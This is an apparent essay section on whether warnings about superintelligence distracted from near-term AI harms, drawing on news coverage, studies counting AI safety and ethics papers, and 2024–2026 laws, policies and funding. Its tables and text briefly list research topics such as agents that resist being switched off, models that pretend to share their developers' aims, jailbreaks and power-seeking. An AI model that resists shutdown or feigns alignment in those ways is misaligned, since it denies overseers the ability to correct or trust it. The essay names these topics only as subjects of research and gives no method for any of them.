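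In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender says the media allow only two positions, that the all-powerful machines are good or that they are bad. She thinks the machines are a fiction. The November interview is itself a counterexample, since it gives this third position plenty of room.

### How much space near-term harms received

The first reports gave very little space to near-term harms. Coxon's posts, as Yeniçağ translated them, don't mention bias, privacy or jobs, so a journalist who did little more than reprint the posts would not have covered those topics either.

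Longer articles did mention near-term harms, though often only in the background or near the end. A Plebe's Site's *Mishmash* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Wall Street Journal article on the alarm that also covered opposition to AI-enabled surveillance cameras and fears of widespread job loss. The article says that "in the background was a drumbeat of pushback against data centers". The blogger objected that people who dislike being watched, or paying more for electricity, aren't really objecting to AI. The newspaper, however, thought these older grievances helped to explain why the new warning spread so fast, which is nearly the opposite of the warning distracting people from them. The November article in Common Dreams has a list that includes mass surveillance and the monitoring of workers, but it comes near the end, after a dozen or more paragraphs on superintelligence.

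Other outlets put near-term harms first. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 led its story with Bender's warning that hype about AI was hiding real damage. *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) quotes her list of harms to the environment, labour, education and healthcare. Her list doesn't include bias or privacy, so a count limited to those two harms would have missed the story.

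These examples show that insiders could reach an enormous audience in early September and face little challenge. They can't show that newspapers ran fewer stories about bias or privacy than they otherwise would have. They are also a poor sample, because critics of the coverage pick out the articles that annoyed them.

A count of stories before and after Coxon's resignation would be better evidence, but it would have to account for other news in those weeks. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and that story also took up news space.

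Stories about bias would be at a disadvantage in the news even if no one talked about extinction. Marisa Porto, a professor of journalism, told Straight Arrow that newsrooms reward whatever is new and rarely go back to ask whether a product worked or what it did to people. Newsrooms can report a resignation the day it happens, but a lender's program may wrongly reject applicants every day for years, and this usually becomes news only when someone sues, publishes an audit or leaks a document. It also took an event, Anthropic's arrival on the stock market, to get Bender on television.

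## How researchers have divided the work

If the distraction hypothesis is right, research on bias and privacy should have suffered as more researchers turned to AI safety. Safety papers have multiplied since 2020, but ethics papers have roughly kept their share of the main AI conferences. Much of the safety research also concerns ordinary engineering problems, such as systems that fail on unfamiliar data, so a count of safety papers overstates how much academics study superintelligence.

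### What counts as a safety paper

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far the two fields have separated. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, dating from 2020 to 2025, and kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". When they tested this filter on papers whose field they already knew, it found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also let in many that belonged to neither field. They therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which of the remaining papers were mainly about safety or mainly about ethics, which reduced the collection to 6,442. In a sample, Gemini's classifications matched those of each of two human readers more than 90% of the time.

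A paper that used only safety keywords counted as "pure safety", one that used only ethics keywords counted as "pure ethics", and one that used both counted as "mixed". There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers, which makes the two fields look about equal in size.

That result depends on a broad idea of safety. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), researchers don't agree on which topics belong to the field. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro defined safety more narrowly, as work to prevent misuse, loss of control and catastrophe from highly capable AI, and to keep it from pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They had a language model apply this definition to 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

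They also compared their results with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers in both collections. Only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety met the narrower definition. Another 31% were about the reliability or explanation of more limited systems, such as image classifiers, and 32% were general machine learning. Agreement was much higher for ethics, where 81% of the papers kept their label.

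A paper can meet the narrower definition without being about superintelligence. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers Silva and Oduro examined were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

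That figure understates interest in superintelligence because each paper could have only one main subject. Someone who fears a deceptive superintelligence might study interpretability to detect lies, and the paper could be counted only under interpretability. But someone who wants a chatbot to make fewer mistakes might do the same research, and an abstract often doesn't reveal the motive.

An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), came to a similar conclusion by a different method. It covered 383 papers published up to November 2023 and sorted them by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included theoretical papers on how to contain a malevolent superintelligence. Kasirzadeh later wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that "only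 a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. About two thirds of the 383 proposed or tested a practical remedy.

The review's search method probably lowered that fraction. The search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of routine engineering. The search also relied mainly on databases of peer-reviewed work, whereas people who worry about superintelligence often publish preprints or write on forums such as LessWrong. The review included some preprints, found by following references from 11 influential papers, but no forum posts.

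In their larger 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly corrected this. They added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including several founded to reduce existential risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They still left out blog posts. One of the two researchers then gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it addressed.

| Risk | Papers with this label |
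|---|---|
| Poor choices in designing a model | 282 |
| Wrongly specified goals or rewards | 145 |
| Inputs unlike the training data | 140 |
| Attacks that slightly alter an input | 130 |
| Instrumental goals, such as gaining power | 120 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) | 82 |
| AI that repeatedly improves itself | 37 |
| Agents that resist being switched off | 34 |
| Models that pretend to share their developers' aims | 33 |

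The labels closest to the argument about superintelligence are instrumental goals, self-improvement, resistance to being switched off, and pretended agreement. Together they cover at most 224 of the 1,780 safety papers, or about 13%, since some papers may have more than one of these labels. Papers with other labels may also concern superintelligence. A paper on wrongly specified goals, for example, might be about a superintelligence like the paperclip machine, or about a simulated robot that has learned to cheat at its task.

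So academics pay much less attention to superintelligence than the number of "safety" papers suggests, even in a collection that includes the organisations most worried about it. These counts all stop before 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face may since have led more researchers to study loss of control.

### Whether ethics research has shrunk

At the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, and they describe it as overshadowing ethics, although the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled.

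Ethics researchers also kept publishing at general conferences rather than withdrawing to their own. At the seven general conferences on machine learning and language, ethics made up 4.2% of papers in 2025, lower than in its best years but close to the 4.1% average for the whole period.

These figures are good evidence that research on near-term harms has not collapsed. Like the data on news coverage and Google searches, they can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster without the interest in safety. They also don't measure how many people moved from one field to the other, which would be more direct evidence of distraction.

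A steady total of ethics papers can also hide neglect of particular harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled 843 papers as about bias in automated decisions, but only 74 as about mass data collection, 15 as about job losses or widening pay gaps, and seven as about unsustainable data centres. The harms ethics researchers have studied most are therefore not the ones that most worry the public or the ones critics now mention most. These counts partly reflect where the two looked, since all their ethics papers came from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, and an economist who studied automation would probably publish in an economics journal.

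### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between the fields by looking at who writes papers together. Their main measure is homophily, which here means the share of co-author pairs in which both researchers are from the same field.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on safety, while Dev, Emma and Farid work on ethics. Ana, Ben and Carla have all written papers with one another, and Dev has written with Emma, Farid and Carla. That makes six links, and all except the one between Carla and Dev are within a group. Homophily, the share of links within a group, is therefore five out of six, or 83%.

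Whether 83% is high depends on how much homophily we would expect if people chose their co-authors at random. Six people can form 15 pairs. If three people work in each field, six of those pairs are within a field, so we would expect homophily of 40%. But if five of the six people work on safety, ten pairs are within a field, and we would expect 67%.

| | Three in safety, three in ethics | Five in safety, one in ethics |
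|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 15 | 15 |
| Pairs within a field | 6 | 10 |
| Homophily expected by chance | 40% | 67% |
| Homophily if five of six links are within a field | 83% | 83% |

The same 83% is therefore a sign of strong separation in the first case and much weaker separation in the second.

The actual figure was 83.1%, for authors with at least two papers in the collection. Among links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. We can calculate from these figures that random pairing would have given about 51%. Safety and ethics researchers therefore write with others in their own group much more often than they would by chance.

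However, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) were "mixed", meaning their papers used both safety and ethics terms. The three published percentages are exactly consistent with one another if every linked author belongs to one side, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the fields.

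On the other hand, the keywords make it easy for an author to count as mixed. The safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation", so a researcher who wrote about validating a hiring program's fairness would count as mixed even with no interest in AI safety. The true overlap is probably smaller than 51%, but these labels don't show by how much.

Roytburg and Miller also report that a few people connect the two fields. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. (The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) In the small network above, every route from one field to the other goes through Carla and Dev.

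But Carla and Dev are in the middle of the network, so they would be on most routes whatever anyone worked on. To check for this, Roytburg and Miller kept all the real links and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The best-connected 5% then lay on 86.4% of the routes, almost as many as before. The finding therefore shows mainly that a few prolific authors connect everyone in AI research, and very little about the divide between safety and ethics.

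Another of their tests suggests a smaller divide. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by a chain of at most five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected this closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

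The choice of conferences may add to the separation, because two of the 12 specialise in ethics, and people who attend them are likely to find co-authors there. Roytburg and Miller also didn't compare safety and ethics with any other pair of specialisms. Speech recognition researchers and robotics researchers presumably write mostly with their own colleagues too, without any quarrel between them. A safety researcher can also read and use *Gender Shades* without writing a paper with someone in ethics.

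### Separate and shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, and found that some risks appeared almost entirely on one side. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, people who have no way to challenge an automated decision, data collected without consent, and the unequal effects of climate change. Safety researchers were nearly alone in studying AI that improves itself, outsiders who tamper with the reward signals an agent learns from, agents that secretly cooperate, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

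The methods differed as well. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do.

Both fields worked on several other problems, though they usually asked different questions about them.

| Shared problem | Typical question in ethics | Typical question in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can people understand and challenge a decision? | Can developers see what a model is doing and control it? |
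| Benchmarks | Do tests of fairness measure the right thing? | Do inflated scores hide weak or dangerous performance? |
| Governance | Who is liable for harm? | How can a system stay reliable throughout its use? |
| Data shifts | Does a fair system stay fair with new groups of people? | Does a system fail when conditions change? |
| Malicious use | Can someone use AI to impersonate another person? | Can someone remove or bypass a model's safeguards? |

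A data shift happens when a system is used on data that differs from its training data. If a lender trains a program on applicants in one city and then uses it in another, the program may become less accurate, less fair or both. The safety and ethics questions then concern the same failure, and researchers could answer both with one test.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method probably makes the fields look more different than they are. They took their ethics papers only from the two specialist conferences, but Silva and Oduro found that about two thirds of ethics papers appear at general ones. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest general conferences, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy, often treating it as a technical problem. Leaving these papers out makes ethics research look more social and less technical than it is.

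One person also assigned all the risk labels. That person saw the papers in random order, which reduces some kinds of bias, but there was no second reader to show how often another expert would have chosen different labels. Small differences between the counts therefore mean little, though one reader's habits are unlikely to explain a gap of 282 papers to 37.

The fields may also be growing closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared papers using a language model that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They found that safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper over the years, but ethics papers have not become more like safety papers in the same way.

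This trend may have more mundane explanations. Silva and Oduro suggest that scientists' use of AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. The sources of the safety papers also changed, because the earlier review stopped in November 2023 and all later papers came from the chosen organisations and individuals. Silva and Oduro found no growing interest in people among safety researchers. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 10.6% of safety abstracts in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts over the whole period.

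Their evidence on race shows how findings in one field can fail to reach the other. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm. Yet some of the others had found that safety measures cause such harm. For example, software that filters out toxic language can work badly for people who write in African American English. Researchers presented this as an ethics problem, mostly at conferences on language or ethics, so the people who build such filters may not have seen it. The study's definitions class most work on social bias as ethics, which exaggerates the split between the fields, but they don't affect the count of papers that used safety vocabulary.

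### Four ways of handling the dispute

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which researchers deal with the tension between the fields. They didn't count how common each one is.

In radical confrontation, people try mainly to discredit the other side. Silva and Oduro come close to this when they follow Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres in tracing AI safety to eugenics. They also quote a dismissive remark from the other side by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Confrontation can be useful when it rests on careful research. Someone who rejects the argument about eugenics can still check Silva and Oduro's count of papers and learn from it.

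Disengagement means refusing to discuss the disagreement. For example, a researcher giving a talk on jailbreaks might be asked whether bias deserves more attention and reply that she only does the technical work. This avoids conflict but leaves stereotypes unchallenged, such as the belief that every safety researcher is a longtermist or that ethics is only about fair algorithms.

In compartmentalised coexistence, safety and ethics researchers share institutions but work separately. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to bring the fields together, but Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Researchers can attend the same conference without having to respond to work from the other field, and problems that belong to both fields may get no attention from either.

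Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer "critical bridging", in which the two sides state their disagreements openly and cooperate on selected problems. The shared problems they found suggest the two sides have plenty to cooperate on, but their study of abstracts can't show that bridging works better than the alternatives.

As a practical form of bridging, Roytburg and Miller propose a single benchmark that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly at the same time. A language filter that blocked abuse but also blocked harmless posts in African American English would pass only the first half of such a test.

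## What laws, public bodies and funders have chosen

Between 2024 and 2026, several governments weakened protections against algorithmic bias while making new rules for the most advanced AI. According to the distraction hypothesis, concern about advanced AI displaced concern about bias. Governments may instead have weakened the protections because companies lobbied against rules that would cost them money, or because politicians who oppose diversity policies attacked anything that resembled one.

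These explanations predict different things. If talk of superintelligence was the cause, the people who dropped a protection should have moved their effort to controlling advanced AI, or at least cited the danger of superintelligence as a reason. If lobbying was the cause, it should also have weakened rules on advanced AI, since those cost companies money too. If opposition to diversity policy was the cause, it should have weakened protections against bias but not those against other near-term harms, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes.

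### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and aimed it mostly at near-term harms. The Act bans a few uses of AI, including compiling databases of faces copied indiscriminately from the web, which is how Clearview built its business. It classes others as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Companies that sell software for these uses must check its training data for bias, keep records and ensure that people can supervise it.

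The warnings of 2023 do not seem to have distracted European legislators from bias and privacy as they negotiated the AI Act. On 14 June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the European Parliament voted to add a ban on the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also voted to make organisations that use high-risk systems assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Both measures survived in the law the EU adopted in 2024, the second in a narrower form. Legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models during the same negotiations, so the Act gained rules on both sides of the debate.

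Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's preamble gives loss of control, help with weapons, harmful bias and damage to privacy as examples. The code of practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply, is narrower. Its signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code suggests considering discrimination and privacy. But a company can conclude that neither is systemic in its case and assess them no further.

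The first draft of the code, in November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list of risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to an optional list. Civil society groups objected that companies would have little reason to assess optional risks. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that the drafters were narrowing a law that already covered fundamental rights.

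The removal of discrimination from the code's main list of systemic risks is the European decision that best fits the distraction hypothesis. Loss of control stayed on the list, and Bengio, who had signed the statement on extinction, was one of the experts who led the drafting. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and discrimination may not qualify because a lender can discriminate with a very simple program. Companies also lobbied for a lighter code. All three causes may have contributed. The change did not affect the Act's separate rules on hiring and lending.

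The EU AI Act's rules for uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027. As of December 2026, the Commission can fine the developer of a frontier model for ignoring the risk of losing control of it, but no regulator can yet use the Act to fine a company for failing to check its hiring software for bias. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

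Critics could fairly call that the wrong order, but lobbying explains the delay better than fear of superintelligence does. The Commission's reasons were late technical standards and burdensome compliance, and European companies had been asking for a pause.

### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute focused on frontier models, but its early work included tests for biased results. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on how criminals and hostile states might use AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

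The institute kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research into making AI systems do what their developers intend. When it stopped working on bias, it also took on more work on fraud and child abuse, which are near-term harms too. The government was therefore choosing among near-term harms rather than dropping bias in favour of superintelligence risk.

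Its mention of free speech alongside bias suggests a political reason. American conservatives had been complaining about both, and three days earlier the US vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that AI must stay free of ideological bias. Britain and the United States both refused to sign that summit's declaration. This evidence is circumstantial, and British ministers said the change was about national security and economic growth. The institute has kept its new name and narrower remit. British regulators still enforce discrimination laws, which did not change, but they don't have the institute's access to unreleased models.

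### Frontier laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their most advanced models and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to test for bias or protect privacy.

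California dealt with those subjects separately. Two days after Newsom signed the frontier law in September 2025, state rules on when employers are liable for discriminatory hiring software took effect. The state's privacy agency has also written rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before using them.

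In California that autumn, however, Newsom vetoed a bill on near-term harms, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. Business groups had opposed the bill, and Newsom said it was too broad and overlapped with the privacy agency's rules.

Companies weakened the frontier laws similarly. California's law is milder than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million while Hochul negotiated changes to the bill. Pressure for stricter oversight has since grown again. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom ordered officials to speed up a newer state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

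### The retreat in Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive American law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the law would have required developers of software that helps decide who gets a job, a place at school or medical treatment to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. It would also have required organisations that used the software to assess its effects every year. The law covered unlawful effects on a group as well as unlawful treatment, so it could have applied to a lender that scores applicants by postcode.

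None of this took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies from 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists other requirements that were dropped, including that organisations have a programme to manage the risks.

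The main duty that remains is to give people notice. A company can still be liable under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that developers and users will split liability according to fault. But the bill gives rejected applicants no new right to sue. Someone in Derek Mobley's position would still have to show that the software wronged him, without the yearly assessments that might have helped.

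One explanation for the retreat is a lawsuit that Musk's company xAI filed on 9 April 2026. xAI argued, among other things, that the law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says to suit Colorado's views on fairness. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. MLex's *US DOJ joins xAI lawsuit challenging Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes a statement in which a senior official accused Colorado of making companies infect their products with "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

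The Justice Department argued in a press release that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. It required companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, which the department regards as forcing them to take race and sex into account, and it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The first objection applies to the idea of algorithmic bias as *Gender Shades* measured it, since that study looked for unequal results, not intent to discriminate.

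The order a magistrate judge issued on 27 April reflected an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* shows. The state promised not to enforce the law for the time being, and xAI put off asking for an injunction. Many people described the order as blocking the law, but no court had decided whether the law was constitutional.

Colorado's retreat from its AI law began before xAI's lawsuit. Polis had expressed reservations about the law's effect on innovation when he signed it, and five other leading Colorado Democrats successfully pressed legislators to delay it in 2025, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). A working group Polis convened published its plan for revisions in March 2026, the month before xAI sued. Technology companies, business groups and some consumer advocates had criticised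 the law throughout. Even Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the law and its replacement, told CBS News that the original had been "pretty aggressive".

Business opposition and worries about innovation therefore best explain Colorado's decision, and opposition to diversity policy explains the federal attack. Neither Polis nor the Justice Department cited superintelligence as a reason. The closest argument was xAI's appeal to "American AI dominance", which resembles the race between countries that the 2023 *Nature* editorial blamed on talk of doomsday. However, a company can want its country to win such a race even if nobody predicts extinction.

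The case gives some support to Müller and Spielkamp's suspicion that a focus on distant dangers suits the industry. xAI sued over rules on bias, yet in 2025 it signed the EU code's chapter on safety and security, which covers loss of control. It refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. But other companies fought California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, so xAI's preferences may not be typical.

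In July 2026, two months after Colorado repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, a federal proposal against state AI laws still named the ban, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The replacement law may have a difficult start. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on its detailed rules for 26 October and that enforcement was still suspended while xAI's case continued.

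Colorado's legislature also shelved three privacy bills in 2026 that would have restricted police access to identifying data, including location records from number-plate cameras, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. By contrast, a Connecticut rule took effect on 1 October despite the September warnings. It requires employers who announce mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved.

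### What Washington had already dropped

The federal government dropped protections against bias well before the alarm of September 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. The order had addressed discrimination and privacy, and had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, so both sides of the debate lost something. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to make unintended discrimination a low priority when enforcing civil rights law. In July he banned the government from using AI models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases or social agendas".

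In the July order, "bias" means almost the reverse of what AI ethics researchers mean by it. The administration tends to treat correcting unequal results as the bias. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the order as a measure to "prevent woke AI".

Washington was more willing to act on other near-term harms. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. If concern about superintelligence had crowded out near-term harms in general, this law should have had trouble passing too. Opposition to diversity policy explains why Washington acted on deepfakes but not on biased lending.

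### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" here covers AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Trump had ordered officials that day to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence".

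The companies agreed to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
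3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes any problems.

These commitments don't mention bias or privacy. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the first commitment in full. The words "areas like" in that commitment would allow a company to add bias and privacy, but an administration that was challenging Colorado's law in court was unlikely to ask for this. The explicit promise about hacking suggests that the summer's break-ins shaped the text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* also connects the break-ins to the promise.

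People who fear superintelligence didn't get much either. The accord creates no legal duties. In mid-September, Amodei had proposed slowing the development of new models and regulating all the leading American companies, and Altman and Musk had publicly agreed. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Gary Marcus noticed the accord contained nothing about slowing down. It also quotes the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, who called the document "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

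The accord fits the argument about regulatory capture better than the one about displacement. If the warnings had persuaded the White House to put superintelligence first, we would expect binding limits on building it.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

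The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, raised their threshold for superintelligence during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which existing models arguably already do. Their announcement when they introduced the bill on 23 September described AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The Orlando Advocate reprinted it as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

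The new department would look for dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Neither the summary nor the announcement mentions bias or privacy. The department might eventually write rules on other subjects, but the sponsors did not promise any.

Sanders had taken a broader approach six months earlier. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate in March, would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. One law would require the government to review AI products before release to ensure that they did not threaten workers' health and well-being, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity. Others would protect jobs and stop data centres from raising people's electricity bills. The bill quotes both a billionaire's prediction of constant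 surveillance and Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction.

Of the American measures here, this change of emphasis is the closest to what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Sanders first proposed to deal with both kinds of harm together, then wrote a bill about one of them after the summer's break-ins. Coxon had little to do with the change, because the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* is dated 3 September, several days before Coxon resigned. But a senator can sponsor several bills at once, and the new bill removes nothing from the old one. This would be displacement if Sanders or his allies had stopped pressing for privacy and civil rights in order to promote the ban, and there is no sign of that so far.

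In this Congress, legislation on near-term harms had made little progress that attention to superintelligence could displace. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would protect people's rights when algorithms are used on them, had got no further than its introduction by June 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's warning came later. A bill on advanced AI can also include near-term harms. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley on testing advanced AI, lists civil liberties and healthy labour markets among the things that AI could endanger.

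The superintelligence ban is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, whether it addresses superintelligence or near-term harms.

### Where the money goes

Nobody publishes a total for spending on either superintelligence risk or near-term harms. A grant for interpretability research may address both, companies rarely disclose what their safety teams cost, and regulators who enforce discrimination law don't usually count cases involving AI separately. The available figures show only the size of particular programmes.

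On near-term harms, ten American foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced a joint programme called Humanity AI in October 2025. On catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy, a large funder in that area that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, invited applications for technical safety research in February 2025. The comparison with AI development uses statements that four large technology companies made to investors in early 2026.

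| Programme or spender | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Planned grants on AI and democracy, education, culture, work and security |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 invitation | About $40 million | One round of grants for technical safety research, only some of it about superintelligence |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | The whole budget, including work on cyberattacks and criminal misuse |
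| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | About $650 billion in 2026 | Planned capital spending, mostly on data centres and chips, some of which serve other business |

The first three rows don't show which side has more money. Humanity AI's funding comes to $100 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy offered in that one round. But Open Philanthropy makes other safety grants, and the foundations behind Humanity AI will spend some of their money on subjects such as education that have little to do with bias or privacy. The institute's budget is public money, intended as much for protecting national security as for preventing a loss of control.

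The timing of the funding is more informative than the amounts. The foundations made their promise two and a half years after the pause letter, when funders had had plenty of time to be distracted. Ford had already increased its grants to Buolamwini's and Gebru's organisations, as recorded in the 2023 test of distraction. Open Philanthropy had been paying for work on catastrophic AI risks since long before ChatGPT, so the warnings of 2023 did not divert its money from bias research. A funder that cancelled a programme on near-term harms to pay for work on superintelligence would be much better evidence of distraction than any total. The sums above include no such case, though a funder could also make the switch quietly by letting old grants run out.

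Spending on AI development is far larger. A year of spending by Humanity AI and the British institute, plus Open Philanthropy's round of grants, comes to roughly $230 million. The four companies plan to spend that much about every three hours.
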